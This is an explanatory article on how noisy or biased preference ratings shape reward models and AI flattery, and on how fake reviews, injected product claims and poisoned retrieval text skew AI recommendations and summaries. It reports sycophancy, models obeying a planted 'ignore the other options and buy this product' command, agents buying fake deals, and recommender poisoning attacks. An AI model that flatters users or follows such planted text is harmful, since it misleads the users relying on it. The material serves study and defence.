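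## How noisy and slanted human ratings shape a model in post-training

A model tuned on human ratings learns to give the kinds of answers raters choose, and raters sometimes choose a longer, friendlier or more agreeable answer over a better one. Similarly, models trained only on genuine requests learned to obey scams.

### From comparisons to a reward

To collect preference data, a developer shows a rater a prompt and two answers, and the rater picks the better one. Some datasets also record how much better it is, and in some the rater is a language model. The developer then needs to turn these choices into a score for any answer, including answers nobody has rated. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each answer a reward $r$ and assumes that the chance of a rater choosing A over B depends only on the difference between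 their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma(r_A-r_B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. Solving for the reward gap gives

$$r_A-r_B=\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of a prediction of the next token. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^{+})-r(x_i,y_i^{-})\big)$$

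Here $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i^{+}$ the answer the rater chose and $y_i^{-}$ the one the rater rejected. The counting argument for pretraining also applies to these ratings. If many raters compare the same two answers, A and B, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability of choosing A equals the share of raters who chose it, whether or not A is correct.

In the last step, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the chatbot from moving too far from the model it started as. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give the standard formula for the best possible trade-off:

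$$\pi(y \mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The starting model gives answer $y$ the probability $\pi_0$, the tuned model gives it $\pi$, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B removes $Z$ and leaves the odds between the two answers:

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\times e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

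Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, using a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO's loss comes from the same formulas, so the arithmetic below also applies to it.

### Random noise narrows the gap

Suppose that careful raters would choose A over B 80% of the time. The reward gap is then $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39. Now suppose that, on a random 20% of comparisons, the rater clicks the wrong button. The share of labels that favour A becomes

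$$0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$$

and the gap falls to $\ln(0.68/0.32)$, or 0.75. A still wins. Random flips at a rate of $\eta$ multiply A's lead over 50% by $1-2\eta$, so they cannot reverse a preference unless they affect more than half of the labels.

If the chatbot starts with even odds of writing A or B and the penalty weight is 0.1, it almost always writes A after tuning on either set of labels. The clean labels make A about a million times as likely as B, and the noisy labels make it about 1,900 times as likely.

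Noise matters more when the preference is weak. If careful raters favour A 52% of the time, 20% of wrong clicks lowers that share to 51.2%. A developer can still detect the preference, but needs nearly three times as many comparisons to do so.

### A shared leaning becomes a habit

Suppose two answers to a request for an opinion on a business plan are equally accurate, but raters choose the more flattering one 60% of the time. The reward gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. If raters cared only about accuracy, the gap would be zero.

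As with the paid headphone reviews, more data makes the reward model's estimate of this gap more certain without shrinking the gap.

Tuning then magnifies the gap. With a penalty weight of 0.1, even starting odds become

$$e^{0.405/0.1}=1.5^{10}\approx 58$$

The chatbot writes the flattering answer 98% of the time, although 40% of raters preferred the plain one. The calculation is the same as for lowering the temperature to 0.1, except that the change is now part of the model.

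| Share of labels favouring an answer | Reward gap | Odds after tuning, penalty weight 0.5 | Odds after tuning, penalty weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 1.5 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 2.3 to 1 | 58 to 1 |
| 68% | 0.75 | 4.5 to 1 | 1,900 to 1 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 16 to 1 | 1 million to 1 |

With a penalty weight of 1, the tuned model would reproduce the raters' 60/40 split, and any lower weight exaggerates it.

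Training would reach these odds if it ran until nothing improved, but developers usually stop well before that. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) set the penalty weight at just 0.001 but stopped after 20 training steps. So how far a real chatbot moves towards flattery depends a good deal on when its developers stop training.

### How noisy are real ratings?

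Pan and colleagues also estimated the noise in five public preference datasets. They used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a trained classifier's predictions.

| Dataset | Who rated | Samples | Flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
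| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

A flag means only that a classifier's prediction did not match the label, so the last two rows do not show that people click the wrong answer almost half the time. SHP takes its labels from votes on Reddit comments, which depend on jokes, timing and luck as well as quality. A classifier that could not predict those votes at all would flag about half of them.

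The kind of label probably matters too. Pan and colleagues study reward models that score one answer at a time. In the three datasets with low figures, raters had scored individual answers for qualities such as helpfulness or severity of harm. HH-RLHF records only which of two answers was better. Its training set has 160,800 comparisons, half the number of samples in the table, so the researchers seem to have split each pair into one "good" and one "bad" answer. Because these labels are relative, a poor answer can be labeled "good" and an excellent one "bad". The predictions of a classifier that scores each answer separately will therefore differ from many of the labels, even if every rater chose well.

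Estimates of noise in the same data also vary. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites work that puts the noise in HH-RLHF at more than 25%. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites 20% to 40% as the usual range for real preference data.

Some of this "noise" is honest disagreement. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates noisy ratings with two pairs of answers. In the first pair, the user wants to move an appointment to 10 a.m., but one answer moves it to 2 p.m., so choosing that answer is a mistake. In the second, one answer offers practical help and the other offers sympathy. The paper describes both as appropriate, yet it treats practical help as the "true preference" and a vote for sympathy as a possible error. Someone who wanted comfort might call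 that vote correct. With only one label per pair, a developer cannot tell a careless rater from one with different values.

Ratings with a low noise estimate can still be slanted. GPT-4 produced the scores in UltraFeedback, and any consistent slant in its scores would be easy for a classifier to learn. If nearly every rater in a dataset preferred flattery, Cleanlab would have no basis for flagging their choices, and it might flag the rare choice of a plain answer instead.

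### How much noise a reward model can take

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which raters rate each comparison on a seven-step scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". They replaced some labels with random ones and tested how often each model still scored the better answer higher on two standard benchmarks.

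| Labels replaced at random | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The model kept much of its accuracy even when three-quarters of its labels were random. This is less surprising given that a random label on a seven-step scale still indicates the correct preference three times in seven. Replacing half of the labels with random ones reverses only about 21% of the preferences, roughly the rate in the worked example above.

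The researchers also tested what they call systematic noise by moving labels one step up or down the scale with equal probability. Accuracy on RewardBench was 84.6% even when they moved every label. They conclude that the method absorbs systematic biases, but these errors are random noise in the terms used here, because they lean in no particular direction. A test of shared bias would have moved every label towards, for example, the longer answer.

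Im and Li explain mathematically why random flips do so little harm. In their simplified setting, a model trained on $N$ comparisons makes almost no errors as long as the flip rate stays below

$$\frac{1}{2}-C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N}}$$

where $C$ is smaller when the two kinds of example are easier to tell apart. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 100,000 shrinks the gap between this limit and 50% about eightfold. The proof assumes that flips strike clear and subtle cases alike in the main version, with a variant in which close calls are more uncertain. Neither version has raters who share a wrong preference.

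Label noise degrades small reward models more. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF with different shares of the labels flipped, then had each model pick the best of 20 answers from a chatbot. GPT-5 compared that pick with the chatbot's ordinary answer. With Llama 3.2 3B as the reward model, the pick won 80.0% of the time with no added flips, 78.3% with 20% flipped and 69.7% with 40%. With Qwen 3 1.7B, the win rate fell from 63.4% to 55.5% and then to 43.9%, so at 40% the chatbot would have done better without the reward model.

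### Opinions and stereotypes in reward models

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) looked for shared leanings in seven open reward models, mostly with data gathered between July and September 2024. Elle had each model score every possible answer to survey questions from the Pew Research Center, then converted the scores into percentages, as if the model were a population of respondents. Elle compared these percentages with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

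The overall match between reward models and people depended mostly on the model. On a second dataset, of people's conversations with chatbots, the match ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the groups that models matched best were largely the same from model to model. In the Pew data, rankings of the groups by how closely each model matched them had an average correlation of 0.67, and the closest matches were people from the American South and people with less formal education.

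The method may produce some of this pattern by itself. A reward model that gives every answer nearly the same score looks like a population evenly split on everything, so it will best match whichever groups disagree most among themselves. The size of the gap between answers' scores also affects the tuned chatbot. Under the formula for tuned odds, score gaps of 0.41 and 1.39 rank the answers identically but produce odds of 58 to 1 and a million to one. This contradicts Elle's argument that chatbots tuned on reward models with the same ranking will turn out alike, and that only the ranking therefore matters.

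The reward models varied widely on stereotypes. In BBQ, where the right answer is often that there isn't enough information, Beaver never selected that option, while a small Pythia model selected it too often. In StereoSet, UltraRM and LLM-Blender gave the stereotyped sentence the highest score more often than the alternative. Several others were about as likely to select the nonsensical ending, so their lack of a stereotype probably reflects poor language comprehension. UltraRM is more worrying because it did well on BBQ, so a developer who tested it only there could have tuned a chatbot on a reward model that favours stereotypes in ordinary sentences.

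Elle tried to correct the models' opinions by prompting the models in three ways to answer for a particular group. Most models matched the group better without the instruction. On StereoSet, such prompts made two models more likely to reward stereotypes and one less likely.

The study does not show where the leanings come from. A reward model begins as a pretrained language model, so it may already contain stereotypes learned from web text. To find out what the ratings add, researchers would have to train the same model on ratings from different groups and compare the results.

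### Flattery

The evidence linking ratings to a model's behaviour is better for sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed about 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. They found that whether an answer matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of whether the rater had chosen it. They also found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed a user's mistake to a correct one.

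This became a public problem on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw it three days later. It first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

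OpenAI's second, more specific explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, was that the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changing the weights of the training signals can make a chatbot more flattering even if raters' opinions stay the same. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a plain one on the main signal and 0.41 higher on the thumbs signal. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the combined gap is −0.16, and with a penalty weight of 0.1 the chatbot gives the plain answer about 5 times as often as the flattering one. At equal weights the gap becomes +0.05, and it gives the flattering answer 1.7 times as often as the plain one.

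Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may also be more slanted than paid raters' judgments. A user may click thumbs-up because the chatbot praised their idea, whereas a paid rater usually reads a stranger's conversation with a chatbot. As with the Facebook vaccine survey, the data include only people who choose to respond.

OpenAI's checks before the launch had the same weakness, because a test of what users like will pass a flattering model if users reward flattery. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but that OpenAI went ahead because users liked it in A/B tests, which show different versions to different people.

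This is OpenAI's own diagnosis. The update combined several changes, and the company has not published a comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings very probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

Later experiments support the idea that people reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (late 2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants who discussed personal conflicts with a flattering model also rated its answers higher in quality, and were more willing to use it again, than those who used a more neutral model.

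### Why corrections for noise don't remove a slant

If a developer knows the flip rate, simple algebra can undo random noise. Wang and colleagues show that when the noisy reward gap is $\Delta$ and the flip rate is $\eta$, the original gap was

$$\Delta^{*}=\ln\frac{e^{\Delta}-a}{1-a\,e^{\Delta}},\qquad a=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

In the earlier example, $\Delta$ is 0.754 and $a$ is 0.25. The fraction is therefore 4, and its logarithm, 1.39, is the gap before the wrong clicks. Wang and colleagues build this correction into the loss, so the reward model learns the original gap directly from noisy labels. With 40% of HH-RLHF labels flipped, the correction raised the Llama reward model's win rate from 69.7% to 72.6% and the Qwen model's from 43.9% to 58.2%.

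The same correction makes a shared slant worse. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the flattering answer and no rater clicked the wrong button. If the developer assumes a flip rate of 20%, the correction raises the gap from 0.41 to 0.69, and the odds after tuning rise from 58:1 to about 1,000:1. If the developer assumes 40%, the formula treats every vote for the plain answer as a mistake, and the gap grows without limit.

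Wang and colleagues recommend setting the assumed rate high when the true rate is unknown, and prove that this is safe. But their proof assumes that one answer in each pair is truly better and that all disagreement is error. The loss also gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict what the model has learned so far, and if most raters like flattery, those labels will tend to come from the minority who don't.

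Other methods allow the error rate to vary from one comparison to the next. Xu and colleagues estimate it from features such as the length of the two answers, since raters may make more mistakes on long texts. Their length features are the average length and the size of the difference, which don't indicate which answer is longer. The method can therefore learn that raters are unreliable on long answers, but it cannot learn from these features alone that raters favour the longer one. Pan and colleagues' first method, SelectiveRM, discards labels that conflict with those of similar answers. They acknowledge that it may fail when errors form a consistent pattern.

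All these methods need information from outside the ratings to distinguish rater bias from a real difference in quality. If 60% of ratings favour the flattering answer, the data look the same whether that answer serves people better or the raters just like praise.

CleanRM adds such information in the form of a small set of trusted labels, which might come from experts or from several people rating the same answer. It works with answers that raters mark simply as good or bad, and estimates two error rates for each answer $x$: $\mu(x)$, the chance that a good answer gets a bad mark, and $\nu(x)$, the chance that a bad answer gets a good one. The share of good marks is then

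$$P_{\text{observed}}=(1-\mu-\nu)\,P_{\text{true}}+\nu$$

CleanRM estimates these rates by searching for values that make the corrected labels resemble the trusted labels on similar answers. It then trains the reward model with a loss that accounts for the estimated rates.

Because the two rates can differ, this method can in principle correct a slant. Suppose raters mark 60% of flattering answers as good, while the trusted labels put the true share at 50%. Estimates of $\mu=0$ and $\nu=0.2$ fit these figures, and solving the equation with them gives 50%. But if the experts who supply the trusted labels enjoy flattery as much as the raters do, they will also mark 60% as good, so both estimates will be zero and the correction will change nothing.

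In tests with 5% of the labels kept clean, CleanRM predicted the true labels better than 20 other methods, as measured by $R^2$, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. On HelpSteer, ordinary training on the noisy labels scored −0.19, the best competing method scored 0.29, and CleanRM scored 0.34. When the researchers replaced the separate error rates with a single rate for all answers, CleanRM's score fell to 0.10. Chatbots tuned with CleanRM's rewards also resisted harmful requests better. On one safety test, Qwen3 8B gave safe answers 79.4% of the time, compared with 66.5% after ordinary training.

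These tests provide little evidence about shared bias, however, because the researchers added the noise themselves. They took the datasets' original labels as the truth, flipped some of them and measured how well each method recovered the originals. If HelpSteer's raters all preferred long or flattering answers, that preference would count as correct, and the method that reproduced it most faithfully would score best.

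A developer can also change what it asks people to rate. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help if people come to regret trusting a flattering answer, but less so if they stay satisfied. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were keen to use the flattering models again.

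## How distorted product reviews and ratings reach AI recommendations

Star ratings in online shops have the same weakness as thumbs-up clicks in ChatGPT, because they come only from people who choose to respond. Sellers can also buy ratings. A chatbot that recommends headphones may have been trained on such reviews, or it may look them up when someone asks.

### Who writes reviews

Most online ratings are very good, some are very bad and few are in between. Hu, Zhang and Pavlou (2009), in *Overcoming the J-shaped Distribution of Product Reviews*, found that four and five stars made up 78% of Amazon ratings from 2005 for books, 73% for DVDs and 72% for videos. A chart of the ratings from one star to five forms a rough J. Ratings for products with more than 2,000 reviews had the same shape, so small samples don't explain it.

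Hu and colleagues attribute distorted ratings to two kinds of self-selection. People who expect to dislike a product rarely buy it, and buyers who find it average rarely review it. The researchers tested this by asking every participant in an experiment to review the same music CD. Most ratings fell in the middle, with only 3% of participants giving it five stars and 7% giving it one, and the average was well below the CD's average on Amazon. Because participants chose neither the CD nor whether to review it, the experiment removed both kinds of selection at once and cannot show how much each contributes.

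*The polarity of online reviews* (Schoenmueller, 2020) examined over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. It identifies an important cause of polarized ratings: people with extreme opinions are more eager to post reviews. Price and prior expectations also affect ratings, according to *Online Reviews* (Bondi and Rossi, 2026), a survey of the research.

Suppose 1,000 people buy the same headphones. If all of them posted a rating, the average would be 3.0 stars, but buyers with strong feelings are more likely to post. The seller then buys 50 five-star reviews.

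| Stars | Buyers who hold this view | Share who post a review | Honest reviews | Reviews including 50 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 20% | 40 | 90 |
| 3 | 600 | 3% | 18 | 18 |
| 1 | 200 | 10% | 20 | 20 |
| Average | 3.0 | | 3.5 | 4.1 |

In general, if $n_s$ buyers would give $s$ stars, a share $r_s$ of them post a review, and the seller adds $f$ fake five-star reviews, the average on the page is

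$$\frac{\sum_s s\,n_s r_s+5f}{\sum_s n_s r_s+f}$$

With ten times as many buyers, the honest reviews would still average 3.5, because self-selection is a systematic bias. But the fake reviews would have less effect unless the seller bought more of them. Fifty fakes among 780 honest reviews would raise the average only to 3.6, and the seller would need 500 to reach 4.1.

Self-selection among reviewers changes the text of the reviews as well as the average rating. Buyers with moderate opinions make up 60% of all buyers but write only 14% of the reviews on the page, so the page gives a model very little information about what the typical buyer thinks.

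### The trade in five-star reviews

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studied how Amazon sellers buy reviews. It found about 23 active Facebook groups on a typical day in 2020. The groups averaged 16,000 members, and sellers posted hundreds of review requests in them daily. The reviewer buys the product, posts a five-star review and receives a refund through PayPal. Sellers also paid a commission, averaging around $6, on about 15% of the products.

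In the weeks after sellers of roughly 1,500 products began recruiting paid reviewers, the products' average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars and the number of new reviews nearly doubled. The rating gain started to fade after about two weeks, while sales stayed higher for at least several weeks. This comparison alone cannot show that the reviews increased sales, but a sudden, temporary change in Amazon's policy let the researchers establish that manipulated ratings have a large effect on sales. When sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and one-star reviews became more common, especially for newer products. He et al. conclude that the products with bought reviews are mostly low-quality. The rise of 0.2 stars is much smaller than the 0.6 in the headphone example, where 39% of all reviews are fake. That example therefore shows a heavy campaign for a product with few honest reviews.

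Nobody knows how common fake reviews are overall. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 British government study, which estimated that at least one in ten reviews were fake on shopping platforms that host third-party sellers.

### Can people or models spot a fake?

Meng and colleagues showed 288 British adults 50 reviews of home and kitchen products. Half came from Amazon, and ChatGPT o1 had written the other half under instructions to vary the length, use slang and make occasional spelling mistakes. The participants judged 50.8% of the reviews correctly, about the same as guessing. They recognised 65.8% of the real reviews but only 35.8% of the fakes.

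None of the seven language models given the same test scored above 50%, and on average they caught 9% of the fake reviews. Grok 3 labeled every review real, which guaranteed it a score of 50%. ChatGPT o1 missed nearly all of the fake reviews it had written. The models' average confidence in their answers was 86%, compared with 67% for people.

People and models made different mistakes. People distrusted glowing reviews, which helped them catch fake praise but led them to reject genuine praise and accept fake complaints. Models tended to classify long reviews as genuine, which is a problem in a shopping assistant because sellers who pay for reviews ask for long, detailed ones.

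The test was limited to 25 fake reviews, all generated by one model, and to detection by models from early 2025. The researchers also drew the 25 "real" reviews from Amazon at random, so if one in ten reviews there is fake, two or three of these may be too. The test measured how well models recognise machine writing, but the reviewers in the Facebook groups were people. Earlier work cited by Meng and colleagues found that detectors trained for the purpose can do better, though other studies suggest they may fail on text from a model they were not trained on.

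A shop can also look beyond a review's text, for example at whether the reviewer bought the product. Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems need trustworthy purchase verification. Verification would stop a program from posting thousands of reviews of things nobody bought, but it would not stop the trade that He and colleagues documented, in which reviewers buy the product and Amazon labels their reviews "Verified Purchase".

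### Review text in training data

Models learn from every token in their pretraining text, so longer reviews carry more weight. If each of the 50 fake headphone reviews is twice as long as an honest one, the fakes make up 39% of the reviews on the page but 56% of the text a model would train on.

Researchers mostly have to infer whether this changes what a chatbot recommends, because few appear to have altered the reviews in a corpus, retrained a chatbot and compared its recommendations. The closest evidence is the experiment described earlier, in which Graf and colleagues planted text favouring one company over a rival. The effect was clearest when the planted text made up 0.1% of the corpus, and reviews of a single product would normally be a far smaller share of a web corpus.

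Developers also deliberately train models on reviews to advise shoppers. Feng and Jiang (2025), in *SUMFORU*, started from 634,969 Amazon reviews. They tuned a small Qwen model to summarise a product's reviews for a particular kind of shopper and score how well the product would suit that person. They discarded reviews of fewer than five words and reviews of more than three stars with no "helpful" votes. They did not check for fakes, and a long paid review with one "helpful" vote would pass both rules.

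The rule about votes also treats praise and complaints differently, because it keeps negative reviews that nobody voted for. It could remove a lot of honest praise. The 25 Amazon reviews in Meng and colleagues' test averaged 0.52 helpful votes, so at least 12 had none. When a product had more than 50 reviews left, Feng and Jiang sampled them to match the original distribution of star ratings, which may have partly corrected the imbalance.

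### Recommenders trained on shopping histories

Recommenders that learn from what customers buy and rate are easier to experiment on, and researchers have designed attacks that insert fake customers into their data. *Review-Incorporated Model-Agnostic Profile Injection Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2024) describes a method that invents a customer's ratings, then uses a tuned GPT model to write a matching review for each one. The reviews have a set topic and tone, and are meant to make the fake customers harder to notice. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) has the same aim. Research on such deliberate attacks does not measure how much the ordinary buying and selling of reviews already distorts recommendations.

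The trade in paid reviews probably affects AI recommendation systems even if they aren't trained on reviews. A paid reviewer places a real order, which enters the shop's records like any other. The higher rating then attracts real customers, whose orders enter the records too. A model trained on purchases has no obvious way to distinguish an order refunded in exchange for a five-star review from an ordinary one.

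Training can also distort recommendations even when every record is honest. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does LLM Focus on the Right Words?*, fine-tuned language models on Amazon shopping histories. Each prompt contained a task description and a customer's purchase history, and the model had to name the next purchase. To see which words mattered, they masked parts of the prompt and measured how much the output changed. Before fine-tuning, the task description and the purchase history had about equal influence. Afterwards, the description had 4.69 times as much influence as the history for toys and 6.58 times as much for clothing.

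This probably happens because the task description appears in every training example, while any one past purchase appears in only a few. So the model learns which product names tend to follow that description, a shortcut that needs no information about the customer.

To find out which products benefit, Wang and colleagues hid the history and calculated how probable the model found each product name $y$ from the task description alone:

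$$r(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log P\left(y_t \mid x^{\text{task}},\,y_{<t}\right)$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the name, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it and $|y|$ the number of tokens. They sorted the products by this score and divided them into five equal groups. The highest-scoring group supplied nearly 80% of the model's top recommendations but only about 20% of customers' next purchases, so popularity cannot explain the concentration. Some of it may come from counting only the top recommendation, which exaggerates small leads just as greedy decoding does.

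To fix this, Wang and colleagues group the tokens of product names by how predictable they are without the customer's history, and give more weight in training to the groups the model predicts worst. The shortcut fails on those groups, so the model has to use the history. This improved recommendations by an average of 24.29% on a standard measure of ranking quality. The researchers warn that without such a fix, sellers would have a reason to write clickbait-like titles that match the prompt instead of making products that suit the customer.

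### Sales claims read at the time of the question

The best evidence that misleading product text changes recommendations comes from experiments that show the text directly to the model. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models 200 shopping requests, each with a handful of products. One product met every requirement, and each of the others failed exactly one requirement. The researchers then added a claim such as "Sold 50k+ units" to one of the slightly worse products and changed nothing else.

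| Model | Picks the best product, no claim | Picks the best product, sales claim on a worse one | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% | 62.5% | −24.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% | 55.5% | −28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 66.5% | −19.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.5% | 71.0% | −18.5 |

The paper reports that Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell by 24.5 points, but the paper's own accuracy figures give a fall of 28.5. Both numbers are uncertain, because the model's accuracy before the researchers added anything ranged from 72.0% to 94.0% across the shopping tests. Falls of a few points in this benchmark therefore mean little. The sales claim stands out because it lowered all four models' accuracy by a wide margin.

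Other additions had less consistent effects. A flash sale notice cut GPT-4o's accuracy by 18 points but barely affected the other three models. A command to ignore the other options and buy this product cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 46 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose slightly. Newer models may have learned to ignore commands hidden in product pages. A fake sales figure is harder to dismiss because it looks like a real one, which would be ordinary evidence.

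That also makes it debatable how bad the mistake is. A shopper might reasonably prefer a bestseller that lacks one minor feature. But the models had a list of requirements and could not check the sales figure, and the claim led them to pass over the only product that met every requirement.

The effect depends on the options being close in quality. In a similar test with job applicants, Tang and colleagues compared the best applicant with rivals who fell short on either one or two of three criteria. When the rivals fell short on two, GPT-4o chose the best applicant at least 98% of the time, whatever the researchers added. A false claim is therefore most useful to a seller whose product is already nearly good enough, as many products on a page of search results are. When the prompt warned GPT-4o to watch for such bias, the drop caused by the sales claim shrank from 19.5 points to 8.5.

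Models that shop for users can turn a bad recommendation into a purchase. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports on 6,156 Christmas shopping runs by nine models. The models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of the runs, but Claude Opus never did, so the weakness is not inevitable.

Sellers may be able to manipulate AI recommendations without making false claims. In *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems*, Nazary and di Noia (2025) changed a few words in film descriptions, for example by adding emotional terms or borrowing phrases from related films. These edits moved obscure films up and popular films down in the rankings of recommenders that use retrieval, and simple checks did not detect them.

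### AI summaries of reviews

Many shoppers now see an AI summary before any reviews. Amazon introduced its version in August 2023. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026) describes how it works. One program finds the keywords that reviewers mention most often, and another classifies each review that mentions a keyword as positive or negative about it. A small language model then turns the results into a paragraph. Reviews that mention none of the keywords do not influence the summary.

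Zhai and Ching argue that this gives fake reviews extra weight. An honest reviewer describes a personal experience, such as a hinge that broke on a flight. A paid reviewer usually has no such story and praises general merits at length, so paid reviews tend to mention the same few things. Suppose 40 of the 50 fake headphone reviews praise the sound, while only 20 of the 78 honest ones mention it, half of them critically. The fakes are 39% of all reviews but 67% of those that count towards "sound quality", and 50 of the 60 mentions the summary uses to judge the sound are positive.

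The Amazon data fit this account. Zhai and Ching could not directly observe which products had fake reviews, so they relied on signs such as low grades from a review-checking service, and treated products that Amazon sells itself as unlikely to have any. Products more likely to have fake reviews had more positive summaries than others in the same category with similar ratings. The difference disappeared among expensive products, where refunding reviewers costs the seller more.

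After Amazon introduced the summaries, the sales ranks of products it sells itself worsened by around 10%, while those of products likely to have fake reviews improved by around 20%. It is less certain that the summaries caused these changes, because many other things could have affected the two groups differently over the same period. The researchers say only that the bias "may" improve the ranks of products likely to have fake reviews.

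Other studies disagree about whether summaries are too positive or too negative. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries of 905 American hotels with 96,630 guest reviews. On a scale from −1 to 1, the summaries averaged 0.94 for positive tone and the reviews averaged 0.71. The gap was widest for hotels with low ratings or few reviews.

The measure may create part of this gap. Quan and Shen used VADER, a program that adds up points for emotional words and converts the total $x$ into a score of $x/\sqrt{x^2+15}$. A total of 4 gives 0.72 and a total of 10 gives 0.93, so a text with more mild praise scores higher even if it is no more enthusiastic. Well-reviewed hotels also score near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for a gap. Summaries plausibly soften criticism, but the size of the effect is doubtful.

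*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite tendency when four models summarised 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews one at a time. The summary's tone differed from the review's in 14.5% to 16% of cases for three of the models and in 34.5% for the fourth, a small Phi model. The most common change was from positive to neutral. Amazon's own summaries have erred in this direction too. *Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales* (The Star, 2023) describes one that mentioned customers' disappointment with the smell of some tennis balls, although only seven reviews of a product with more than 4,300 ratings had complained of it.

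These results are compatible because the systems do different jobs. A model that condenses one enthusiastic review tends to tone it down. A system that picks out common themes can exaggerate a rare complaint or a batch of paid praise, depending on which themes it selects.

AI summaries that change the tone of reviews can affect what people buy. In an experiment described in MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased*, 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of them. Among those who read the summaries, 84% said they would buy the product, compared with 52% of those who read the originals. The researchers chose extreme cases, such as summaries that turned a clearly negative review into a positive one, so the typical effect must be much smaller.

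### Stem-cell clinics in chatbot answers

Commercial text also reaches chatbots' health advice. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes how researchers asked six chatbots questions such as whether stem cells can cure Alzheimer's disease or help with autism or cerebral palsy. The 540 queries produced 5,025 links to sources. Of these, 49.1% led to research institutions, 23.4% to businesses that sell treatments, and only 3.7% to governments and other public institutions.

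| Chatbot | Links to for-profit providers |
|---|---|
| Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

Jeremy Snyder, who led the study, says many of these clinics make unsupported claims about what stem cells can treat. The chatbots presented the information as established fact with a small link beside it, so a reader could easily mistake a sales page for a medical authority.

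Among the for-profit links, 17.3% led to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that does not involve stem cells and that none of the questions mentioned. The researchers believe that these clinics published pages about stem cells to appear in related searches. If such pages rank well in a search engine, a chatbot that relies on that engine is more likely to use them too.

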